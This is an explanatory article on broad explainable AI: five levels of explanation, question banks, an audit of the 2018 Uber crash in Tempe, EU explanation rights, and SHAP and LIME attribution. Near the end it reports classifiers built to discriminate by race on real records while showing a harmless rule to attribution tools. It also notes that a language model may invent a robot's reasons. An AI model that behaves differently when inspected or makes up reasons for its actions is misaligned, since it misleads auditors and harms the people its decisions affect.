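# Broad explainable AI: combining several technologies to explain an AI system's behaviour at several levels

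## What broad explainable AI is and its five levels of explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It began in the 1970s with expert systems, which reasoned with hand-written rules and could print the rules behind a conclusion. Interest revived in the 2010s, when machine learning spread and its models became too complicated for users, and often developers, to follow. Broad explainable AI (Broad-XAI) is a research programme within this field. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues named it in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (2021), where they proposed combining explanations from several components of a system into one coherent account of its behaviour, delivered in conversation with the person asking.

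Broad explainable AI started from the complaint that most explanation methods only show a developer how one input led to one output. That is enough for an image classifier, which has no motives to explain, so the developer only needs to see which part of the picture mattered. People who share a road with a self-driving car also want to know things like what it was trying to do, what it expected of them and which rules it was following.

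Dazeley and colleagues took their example from the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. They list explanations that a car in such a situation might have to give, without claiming to explain the crash itself. Perhaps the car did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. Perhaps it was keeping to the right lane because its exit was coming up, or it took the person to be giving way, or it had the right of way and assumed that the person would expect it to drive on. Several of these could be true at once, but standard methods supply only the first kind of explanation, a failure of recognition. Preliminary findings on the real crash suggest a different explanation. The car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact, and 1.3 seconds before impact its software determined that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to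 prevent erratic driving. An explanation may therefore also have to include a setting that somebody chose.

### Narrow, broad and strong

A narrow explanation describes how one input led to one output, without covering goals, other agents or social rules. An older distinction separates local explanations, which concern a single decision, from global ones, which concern a system's behaviour across all its outputs. Narrow explanations are mostly local, but a local explanation need not be narrow. For example, "Why did you not give way just then?" is a question about one decision, but the answer may well involve goals and traffic law. Broad-XAI mainly provides local explanations of this broader kind.

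The programme's founding paper uses "broad" in two senses. An explanation can be broad because researchers extract interpretations from several base algorithms and merge them, or because it spans several of the levels set out below. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, add that the result must be coherent and must fit the communication needs of the explainee, the person who receives it. The two senses usually go together, but an explanation can be broad in only the first. For example, if one neural network recognises objects and another picks a steering angle, merging an account of each gives an explanation from two algorithms that covers neither goals nor people.

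"Strong" is a much looser term. Dazeley and colleagues use it in their abstract, by analogy with "strong" AI, for the high-level explanations they want to move towards. They never define it or give a test for whether a system has achieved it, so it is better read as a direction for research than as a grade for systems.

### The five levels

The levels come from cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds through behaviour, where the standard example is the vervet monkey. A vervet gives an alarm call when it sees a snake in the grass. If it has zero-order intentionality, it has no motive for calling; danger triggers the call. A monkey with first-order intentionality acts on a belief or a desire, such as the belief that a predator is near or a craving for sweet fruit. Second-order intentionality involves another mind, as when a zoo monkey sees the keeper come in with a bucket and concludes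 that the keeper intends to feed it. Ethologists disagree about whether such a monkey grasps an intention or merely predicts what the keeper will do next, and the same disagreement arises about machines.

Dazeley and colleagues turn this ladder into four levels of explanation and add a fifth kind, the meta-explanation, alongside them. The answers below are made up for the example of a car that fails to give way to a person pushing a bicycle.

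| Level | What the explanation covers | What the car might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive (zero-order) | How the system reacted to its immediate input | "I detected a person pushing a bicycle towards my lane." |
| Disposition (first-order) | Which goals, priorities, beliefs or memories moved the system | "I was staying in the right lane because my exit was close." |
| Social (second-order) | How the system's model of others' mental states changed its decision | "I took the person to be giving way." |
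| Cultural (Nth-order) | How the behaviour that others expect of the system changed its decision | "I had the right of way, so I assumed the person expected me to continue." |
| Meta (reflective) | How the system produced or selected an explanation | "I inferred 'giving way' from the person's slowing pace." |

Reactive explanations are the foundation, since every other level depends on what the system perceived. Many counterfactual explanations are reactive. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, the car would have braked if the bicycle had been a metre further left. Counterfactual explanations also work at higher levels, where the difference might be a goal.

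Disposition explanations require a system with goals, beliefs, priorities or memory that affect its behaviour. The paper calls this internal state the system's *Merkwelt*, extending the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a species perceives it. Its example is a robot that takes the long way round a room. To understand why, an onlooker needs to know that the robot has a secondary objective, to avoid damage, and that a vase stands in the narrow part of the direct route. A list of what the robot's camera saw would not explain the detour.

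Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, is one way to build a system with goals. At each time step $t$, the agent receives the state of its environment, $s_t$, and chooses an action, $a_t$. At the next step it receives a numerical reward, $R_{t+1}$, and the new state. Over many trials it learns a policy, a mapping from states to actions that gains as much reward as possible. Dazeley and colleagues see this process as well suited to explanation. The agent reaches each state only because of what it did in the previous one, so the sequence forms a causal chain, unlike a classifier's cases, which are independent of each other. Someone can therefore explain an action by what it leads to. When the agent uses a neural network, as in deep reinforcement learning, a broad explanation has to combine an account of how the network interpreted the current state with an account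 of the goal.

A BDI agent is easier to explain because its beliefs, desires and intentions are explicit data structures that a programmer can read. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a design in which a BDI agent chooses the system's behaviour using sensor input and user-defined plans, and a separate explainer answers the operator's questions. The explainer can draw on a log of the agent's goals and behaviour. However, readable data structures do not guarantee a useful explanation. Some earlier explainers for BDI agents work through debugging features, which suits software developers better than other users.

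Dazeley and colleagues say that many systems have no disposition worth explaining. A decision tree or an image classifier has no aim beyond making its prediction, and if an agent has one fixed goal that its user chose, repeating that goal to the user adds little. This level of explanation becomes useful when goals compete or change during operation.

Social explanations require an actor model, which is a model of another person, animal or machine that includes something like their internal state. If the car's software only predicts where pedestrians will walk, the car can report the prediction but cannot explain it in terms of what a pedestrian wanted.

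The cultural level adds the other person's expectations of the system. When two people walk towards each other in an Australian shopping centre, one steps to the left, expecting the other to do the same and knowing that the other expects it of her. In the United States, where people step to the right, stepping left might cause a collision. Similarly, a car that gave way to everybody in every situation might never get anywhere, and it would confuse drivers who expected it to take its turn. The "N" is there because the recursion has no natural end. I can model what you expect me to expect of you, and so on.

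### Why the levels start from the machine

Standard psychology textbooks explain human behaviour at three levels: social and cultural, personal, and biological. Explanations start at the social level and move down when someone needs more detail. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that drew on more than 250 social science publications, Miller (2018) advised AI researchers to adopt an existing model of levels, such as Aristotle's four causes, or another sensible one.

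Dazeley and colleagues begin with the simplest thing the software does, reacting to input, and add a level for each further kind of process that shapes the decision. They decided against borrowing a human scheme because AI systems do not use the socially focused thinking that people do, and their decisions come mostly from data.

A level of explanation applies to a system only if the system contains a matching process. A car that has no model of pedestrians, for example, cannot give a social explanation, even if its passenger wants one. People still ask for explanations from the top down, so someone has to design a way to translate their questions into the system's levels. The case for basing the levels on ethology rather than psychology is a design argument without experimental support. Nobody has shown that developers who use levels based on animal behaviour build better explanations than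 developers who start from Aristotle's ideas.

### Finding causes and telling people

The translation depends on Miller's distinction between the cognitive and social processes of explanation. In the cognitive process, the explainer identifies the causes of an event and selects some of them. In the social process, the explainer and explainee interact until the explainee knows enough to understand those causes. Miller insists that extracting a causal chain and displaying it is causal attribution, which does not by itself explain anything to a layperson.

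In Broad-XAI, the social and cognitive processes form a cycle. The social process works out what type of answer the person needs and how general it should be, the cognitive process finds causes or counterfactuals to match, and the social process then puts them into a suitable form. Because the two processes are separate, the machine's decision-making need not resemble human thought, as long as its results can be turned into a form people can use. The later paper *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024) extends the social side with a co-constructive view, in which explainer and explainee develop the explanation together and its course shifts as understanding grows, whereas an older definition treated the explainee as a passive receiver.

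Dazeley and colleagues require their scheme to reflect three features of human explanation that they take from Miller. One is contrast, since people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, which often goes unspoken. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either. Similarly, the car's answer "My exit was close" may explain why it stayed in its lane rather than swerving left, but it does little to explain why it did not brake.

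Foils are easy to confuse with counterfactuals. A foil is a different outcome that the questioner had in mind, while a counterfactual, in the causal sense, is what would have happened if the cause had been absent.

Attribution concerns how people explain behaviour. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. The participants described the shapes' movements in terms of intentions, emotions and personality. This is folk psychology, which in Miller's phrase describes "how we think we think". People use it on each other all the time, whether or not beliefs and desires actually cause behaviour.

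Selection means picking one or two causes from a possibly endless number. People's choices are biased, for example towards whatever was abnormal. A complete account of why the car drove on would include millions of numerical weights, and a passenger would learn nothing from it.

Selecting and fitting an explanation in this way risks making it convincing without being faithful, that is, without correctly describing what produced the behaviour. Miller acknowledges that if the aim is to win a person's trust or prompt some good action, a less likely explanation that convinces might serve better than the true one. Such an explanation would be disastrous for a crash investigator. The risk of unfaithful explanations is the main reason the scheme includes meta-explanations.

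### Is talk of a machine's beliefs explanation or anthropomorphism?

Heider and Simmel's film shows that people naturally attribute motives, even to triangles that have none. This is awkward for Broad-XAI, because a car's explanation such as "I believed the person was giving way" may exploit the same reflex.

Dazeley and colleagues define a belief as a predefined or learnt "truth" about the environment, such as the stored location of an object that the agent can no longer see. They define a desire as a predefined or learnt aim. Neither requires consciousness or anything like feeling.

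The philosopher David Chalmers defends this modest usage more fully in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that it is hard to understand an AI system without knowing its goals and its models of the world, because the same content can play different roles. A system that represents the fact that lenders often deny loans to some group is very different from one that has this as its goal, and a list of active concepts would not distinguish them. To avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds, Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes". For example, a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70, and we can say this without deciding whether it has a mind. Chalmers also accepts that better categories may have to replace belief and desire, which Patricia and Paul Churchland regard as crude folk terms.

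The thermostat example helps address the concern about anthropomorphism, but it could make the disposition level trivial, since almost any device with a set point would qualify. The earlier reply about fixed goals answers this objection reasonably well. Such a device does have a goal, but explaining it is seldom worth the time.

There is evidence that people like explanations of this kind. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people explain a vehicle's behaviour in 14 driving scenarios and asked 382 others to rate the explanations. Raters judged explanations that gave a purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones, and how purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of its rated quality. Participants referred to mental states as readily for autonomous vehicles as for human drivers.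 However, because human onlookers wrote the explanations, the ratings are evidence about what satisfies an audience, and they would probably have been much the same if the software had contained no goals.

"The car believed the person was giving way" explains the car's behaviour only if the car has an internal state that corresponds to the belief, and changing that state would have changed what the car did. In a BDI agent, a programmer can point to the entry for that belief and edit it. Someone first has to find the corresponding state in a large neural network, and until then the sentence is a guess about why the car acted as it did.

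### Are the levels really distinct?

Suppose the car has a neural network that predicts whether pedestrians will cross, and an engineer shows that the prediction depended mostly on the angle of the person's head. Dazeley and colleagues classify this explanation as reactive, even though it concerns a person's intentions, because it describes how a model turned input into output. A social explanation must also say how the prediction affected the car's decision, for example that the car kept its speed because it predicted that the person would wait.

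The level of an explanation depends on which influence it explains, whatever the subject matter. This rule is easy to apply to a system with separate parts, but much harder to apply to a single network trained to go straight from camera images to steering. Such a network may well have learned something about how pedestrians behave, but it has no separate prediction step that feeds into a decision, so there is no obvious place where reactive explanation ends and social explanation begins.

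The definitions also overlap. The social level covers an agent's awareness of its own mental states as well as other actors', which closely resembles disposition. A system that tries to change people's beliefs ranks above the ordinary cultural cases by order of intentionality, yet the authors say that a disposition approach could explain it, since persuading is its goal. For a purely reactive system, a reactive explanation also counts as a meta-explanation. The sentence about the person expecting the car to continue is the car's highest-level answer in one passage, but in another it comes from the actor model's influence on behaviour, which the authors elsewhere label social.

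Despite these problems, the levels are still useful as a checklist of things to ask about a decision, which is most of what a designer needs. They work less well as categories, because two engineers might not sort the same explanations the same way. Anyone who wanted to measure how "high" a system's explanations reach would first need sharper definitions.

### A view from communication theory

Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, approach the problem through the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that society consists entirely of communication. Luhmann divided communication into information (what someone selects to convey), utterance (the form it takes) and understanding, which arises when an observer distinguishes the information from the utterance. On this account, designers can build an explainer that handles information and utterance, but they cannot build in understanding,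 because it depends on the observer and the social system in which the observer is acting. A doctor interprets a prediction according to medical protocols, while a court would want something else from the same prediction.

Keenan and Sokol call Broad-XAI complementary to their own approach and suggest using Luhmann's theory to structure the cultural level, which is the least developed of the four in the original paper. They are more sceptical about conversation. They argue that computers do not understand their own operations, so an explainer can only simulate communication, and its designers must anticipate how an exchange might continue.

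They also change the scheme, apparently without meaning to. Their main text presents the levels much as Dazeley and colleagues do, as levels of the *agent's* decision, but an appendix treats them as levels of the *explainer*. There, first-order explanation concerns the purpose the explainer is supposed to serve, and second-order explanation concerns its predictions of what its audience expects. If a car tells a worried passenger exactly which pixels it took for a bicycle because it has predicted that she will ask this next, the explanation is reactive on the original reading. In the appendix's version, it is second-order.

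For Luhmann, communication succeeds when people accept it as a basis for further communication, whether or not they understand it accurately. Dazeley and colleagues likewise let a conversation end when the explainee has no more questions, a state they call quiescence. Both standards describe how explanations between people end, but a false explanation can meet either of them.

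## Deciding which explanations a system owes and can give

Because a false answer can end a conversation as well as a true one, designers cannot rely on satisfied users to tell them that an explainer works. They have to settle in advance what people will ask and which parts of the system could answer truthfully. Dazeley and colleagues supply the levels and a model of the system's parts, and other researchers supply the audiences and the questions. Together these give a procedure:

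1. List the people who may want an explanation.
2. Collect the questions that each group asks.
3. Assign each question to the level or levels that could answer it.
4. Check whether the system has a component whose workings the answer would describe, and whether it keeps a record of them. If not, build one or admit that the system cannot answer.

The example here is an invented self-driving car. It is travelling in the right lane of a city road, close to its exit, with one passenger. A person pushing a bicycle walks towards the lane and slows down. The software predicts that the person will give way, and the car drives on without braking. The person stops short of the lane and nobody is hurt, but both the person and the passenger want to know why the car did not give way. Separate pieces of software recognise objects, keep track of goals, predict what other people will do and choose a manoeuvre,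 and the car logs the output of each. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had different software, and that crash comes up below as a separate, real case.

### Audiences

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The draft has a separate transparency scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. These grades are unrelated to the five levels of explanation.

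For users of a robot, grade 1 is a manual, grade 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and grade 4 is one that answers "what would you do if...?" For accident investigators, who need records more than conversation, grade 2 is a log of the robot's sensor inputs, user commands and movements, with the date and time. Grade 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, and grade 4 adds the reasons for them.

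The passenger in the invented car is a user, and the person with the bicycle is a bystander. The draft does less for bystanders. Winfield and colleagues outline a scale for bystanders that starts with the machine identifying itself as autonomous and goes on to warnings and information about the data the machine collects. Yet the social and cultural levels of explanation are largely about people like the one with the bicycle, who had to guess what the car would do.

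Under the draft, an ethical risk assessment determines which grade a product needs. In one worked example, a fictional maker of hospital vacuum cleaners decides against a "why" function because the robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. The maker records this reason, which is good practice when leaving out an explanation. A similar reason seems unlikely to justify the same decision for a car on a public road. The IEEE has since issued the standard as 7001-2021, and *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a service-robot experiment whose design followed it.

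### Questions

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a bank of questions that people might ask about an AI system. They first listed the questions that available explanation methods could answer. Then they interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, whose accounts yielded 170 user questions. The bank's categories already covered 124 of these. Of the other 46, they dropped 22 that made sense for only one product and condensed the rest into five new forms of question.

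Four of the nine main categories concern the system as a whole: its training data, output, performance and overall logic. The other five are "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different result) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the result).

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) presents the question bank as a tool for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Such models mostly have no changing goals and no view of what other people expect, so the bank lacks categories for these, which Broad-XAI needs. The bank is still useful for a car, because the same form of question can be asked at different levels. "Why did you not see me?" and "Why did you not change lanes?" are both "why not" questions, but the first is about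 perception and the second about goals.

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tried the bank's 49 questions on recordings of 12 art historians using an image search system. They had to add 11 questions, including one about who was responsible for the system. They also found it hard to tell some of the original questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is. A designer should therefore use the bank to prompt interviews with real users rather than as a substitute for those interviews.

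A much larger collection of questions now exists for robots. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and gathered 1,893 questions. The most common type, at 21.4%, was about details of how the robot carried out its task. Questions about its capabilities made up 12.6%. Participants rated questions about how the robot would handle difficult hypothetical situations and how it made sure its actions were correct as the most important. "Why" questions ranked second from last.

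This finding fits poorly with Broad-XAI, whose levels are mainly ways of answering "why". However, the videos were short demonstrations of robots doing chores, and only a few of the written reports included failures. Someone who has just had to stop for a car may care more about "why" than someone watching a robot fold shirts. The finding is still a good reason to collect all kinds of questions before sorting them. The questions also varied with experience, with novices asking relatively more about what the robot had done and the state of the room, and experienced users asking more about difficult situations and decision-making.

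In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) studied what people ask a self-driving car. Their 17 participants each watched six half-minute driving videos, four of which showed a crash or near-crash, and typed questions to what they thought was the car. A hidden researcher wrote the replies from expert annotations of each video, or answered "I don't know" when the annotations did not cover the question. The participants asked more than 300 questions, in which they tried to diagnose the car's condition, find out what such cars can do in general, and contest its decisions. Contesting a decision goes beyond asking for its causes, because the passenger also wants to know whether it was right, which none of the five levels covers. The footage showed human drivers, so the study is evidence about what passengers ask, not about what a real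 self-driving car could answer.

### Matching questions to components

Dazeley and colleagues assume that a system that can explain itself at all five levels has at least four components. Perception turns sensor data into features, such as objects and their positions. The Merkwelt model holds the system's goals, beliefs, priorities and memory. The actor model predicts what others will do. The behaviour model uses all of this to choose an action.

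Explanations at most levels describe how one component influenced another. A reactive explanation describes how perception influenced behaviour, a disposition explanation how the Merkwelt influenced behaviour, and a social explanation how the actor model influenced behaviour. A cultural explanation describes how the actor model influenced the Merkwelt, or the reverse. A meta-explanation describes how any component or explanation came to its result.

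It seems better to follow the paper's definition than its diagram, and to count an answer as cultural only if it refers to behaviour that others expect of the system. In one of the paper's examples, a system predicts that someone will step into its path and switches to a safety goal. The actor model changes the Merkwelt in this case, but the change does not depend on anyone's expectations of the system.

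The table applies this to questions for the invented car.

| Question | Level | Influence to describe | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What did you detect just before you reached me?" | Reactive | Perception on behaviour | Detected objects, with times |
| "Why were you in the right lane?" | Disposition | Merkwelt on behaviour | Active goals and their priorities |
| "Why did you not slow down when I came towards you?" | Social | Actor model on behaviour | The predicted action and the manoeuvre chosen because of it |
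| "Did you assume I expected you to keep going?" | Cultural | Actor model on Merkwelt | The expectation and the goal or priority it changed |
| "How did you work out that I was giving way?" | Meta | How the actor model reached its prediction | The inputs and method of the prediction |
| "Why did you not give way?" | Any of the first four | Whichever influences changed the decision | All of the records above |
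| "Who decided how hard you may brake?" | None | None between these components | Settings and design records |

A system owes an explanation at a given level only if it has the matching component and that component's contents can vary. A plain image classifier has one aim that never changes, so it owes no explanation at the disposition level. The car in the invented example could have been aiming for a different exit or had a different order of priorities, so its goals can help explain why it stayed in its lane.

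The check matters more now that a language model can produce a fluent answer to any question. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without logs and suitable explanation methods, a language model may make up a robot's reasons. The P7001 draft defines transparency as an honest transfer of information, which rules out invented reasons. If the car kept no record of its priorities, the right reply to the question about the lane is the hidden researcher's "I don't know".

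In *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences*, Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga (2022) provide a form for recording these decisions. It lists a user group, what the group knows, what it asks and why, what needs explaining (the model, the data or a single decision), and the methods used to answer the questions. Each group needs its own form. For a system that looks for bone fractures in X-rays, clinicians might ask why it marked an image and want to see similar ones, while administrators would want to know whether it saves time. For Broad-XAI, a designer would have to add the level of each question and the component that answers it.

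### The Tempe crash as an audit

The crash that Dazeley and colleagues use as their example shows what happens when someone checks plausible explanations against a detailed record. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, later published its final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

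At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached in the right lane at about 45 mph. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its software tracked her until the crash. The software interpreted her as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
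| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

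Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her tracking history. It then had to predict her path from the new label, without any record of her steady movement across the road. It could assume by default that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, but it treated unknown objects as stationary.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a rate of change of 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, which Uber called action suppression. It did not alert the operator when this period began. After that second, it still could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned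 a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Uber used action suppression to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, which matches the fear of erratic driving in the preliminary findings.

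The failure to recognise a person pushing a bicycle is the best supported of the four candidate explanations. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. But the explanation "I did not see her" would have been false, because the car had detected her more than five seconds earlier.

The second candidate explanation was that the car's goal was to stay in the right lane for its exit. The car was in the right lane and had planned a right turn at the next intersection, but nothing in the NTSB record suggests that this plan stopped it from avoiding her. The car was slowing slightly for the turn, and 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to steer around her on the right. An explainer could give this answer using only true facts about the car's goals and still mislead people.

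The software predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Nothing supports the idea that the car interpreted her as giving way. A truthful answer at the social level might have been "I predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane, so I kept to my course." Even that would overstate the software's understanding of her, because the "goal" behind the prediction was a default for that type of object and involved no model of what she was thinking.

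The NTSB also describes no component that modelled what the pedestrian expected of the car, so the fourth candidate explanation, about right of way, fails as well. A traffic convention did affect the outcome, but through the designers, who had not given the software an explicit goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The car could not have given this convention as its own reason, although Uber's engineers could have.

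Neither the braking limits nor the suppression period fits naturally into the four levels, though Dazeley and colleagues mention wrong settings and manufacturing faults as other possible causes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An explainer that covered only the car's four components would have left out all of this.

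To explain its behaviour truthfully, the car would have needed to log every classification with its time and sensor, each loss of tracking history, and each predicted path with the default goal behind it. It would also have needed to log the plan in force at each moment, the start and end of action suppression, the limit that ruled out braking, and the fact that Volvo's system was off. Uber held much of this data, and investigators built their timeline from it. However, the reason for suppressing action came from the company. Finding out who chose that rule and why requires a design record, since a log entry can show only that the software withheld braking.

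Counterfactual explanations need other evidence, because logs don't show what would have happened otherwise. Volvo and Uber both offered such evidence about the crash, though each had an interest in the results. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own braking system switched on. Assuming perfect sensors, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised her and started braking more than four seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported.

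### What EU law requires in late 2026

Two European rules give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The first is in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which the EU Court of Justice interpreted on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

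This duty covers explanations at the reactive level, which are often counterfactual. The word "actually" excludes a convincing account of a procedure other than the one used.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's role is a fact about the organisation's procedure, so it falls outside the five levels. The explanation of the main elements will usually be reactive, though it could include priorities if the decision weighed one aim against another. Neither rule expressly requires a social or cultural explanation.

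The right to an explanation in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The right is in a different chapter from those duties, in a section headed "Remedies", so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on a system counting as high-risk, so December 2027 is the safer date for anyone hoping to rely on it.

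Neither right helps the person with the bicycle much. Article 86 does not cover self-driving cars, and a car's choice to keep its speed is probably not the kind of decision about personal data that the court had in mind. The makers of the hypothetical car will have to decide what explanation they owe a bystander, and the risk of injury is a better guide than either law.

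## Explaining what a learned model perceived and predicted

The hypothetical car's log shows that its software classified the person with the bicycle as a pedestrian, and gives the score. It does not show what in the camera and radar data led to that score, or to the prediction that the person would give way. A reactive explanation is needed to identify these causes.

Dazeley and colleagues list questions that people ask at this level, such as which input features mattered most, whether changing one factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases led to different decisions. No single method handles all of them. Most of the general-purpose methods date from the 2010s, and much of the research since then has examined when they mislead.

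### Sharing out the credit for a detection

Suppose the car's detector gives a "pedestrian" score between 0 and 1 and relies on two cues, the person's shape and motion. It reports a pedestrian when the score reaches 0.5. Engineers run it on the same scene with each cue present or hidden.

| Cues available | Score | Pedestrian detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | No |
| Shape alone | 0.30 | No |
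| Motion alone | 0.20 | No |
| Both | 0.70 | Yes |

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. One way to do this comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to split a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built SHAP, a widely used attribution method, on his solution.

The calculation adds the cues one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. If shape comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. If shape comes after motion, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.70, a gain of 0.50. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Motion gains 0.10 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so it receives 0.25. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.60. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, where $v(S)$ is the score with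 only the features in $S$ available, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so the software usually samples some of them or takes advantage of the model's structure.

Hiding a cue can lower the score by more than that cue's Shapley share. On their own, shape and motion would add 0.20 and 0.10. The other 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley calculation gives half of it to each. If the motion is hidden, the score falls to 0.30 and the car fails to detect the person. Subtracting motion's share from the total would wrongly give 0.45, which is also below the threshold. But if the threshold were 0.4, the subtraction would wrongly suggest that the car still detects the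 person. Hiding the shape also prevents detection, so both cues are equally necessary even though shape gets more credit.

A Shapley value shows how much each cue contributed to the score, but not whether the detector would still have detected a pedestrian who had been standing still. An engineer should answer that second question by running the detector without the motion cue. The question is realistic because the Uber car in Tempe kept discarding its record of how the pedestrian had moved.

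*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another popular attribution method. LIME approximates the model's behaviour near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

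With equal weights, LIME happens to reproduce the Shapley values on the four scores above. If each hidden cue instead halves a copy's weight, LIME gives shape 0.40 and motion 0.30. This difference is not an error, because the weighted version describes how the detector behaves close to this scene, using an engineer's definition of "close".

Attribution is most useful for debugging. Dazeley and colleagues retell an urban legend about a network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned the direction of the trees' shadows, because the photographer had taken the tank pictures in the morning and the rest in the afternoon. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created a real case by training a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and LIME highlighted the snow.

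### When attributions disagree

In practice, attribution methods disagree far more than LIME and SHAP do on two cues. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most, and sometimes about whether a feature counted for or against a prediction. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and tended to rely on a favourite method.

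Correlated features cause some of the trouble. Suppose that the car measures the person's speed by both radar and camera, that the two always agree, and that the detector uses only the radar value. To score the scene "without radar", the software has to replace the radar value with another speed. If it picks one at random from other scenes, the camera rightly gets no credit, but the detector is tested on scenes in which the sensors disagree, which never happens on the road. If it picks a speed that fits the camera's reading, the scenes are realistic, but the camera gets half the credit even though the detector never uses it. The first method is better for finding out what the detector uses, though neither is right for every purpose.

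Unrealistic test inputs can also let a model's builder hide how it treats real cases. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race on real people's records but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. Because LIME and SHAP test a classifier largely on artificial records, their attributions mostly reflected the harmless rule.

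In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied attribution methods that, like SHAP, make the shares add up to the output and treat sums of models consistently. They proved that, for reasonably rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. They recommended defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, as the engineers did when they hid the motion cue.

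### Heat maps that ignore the model
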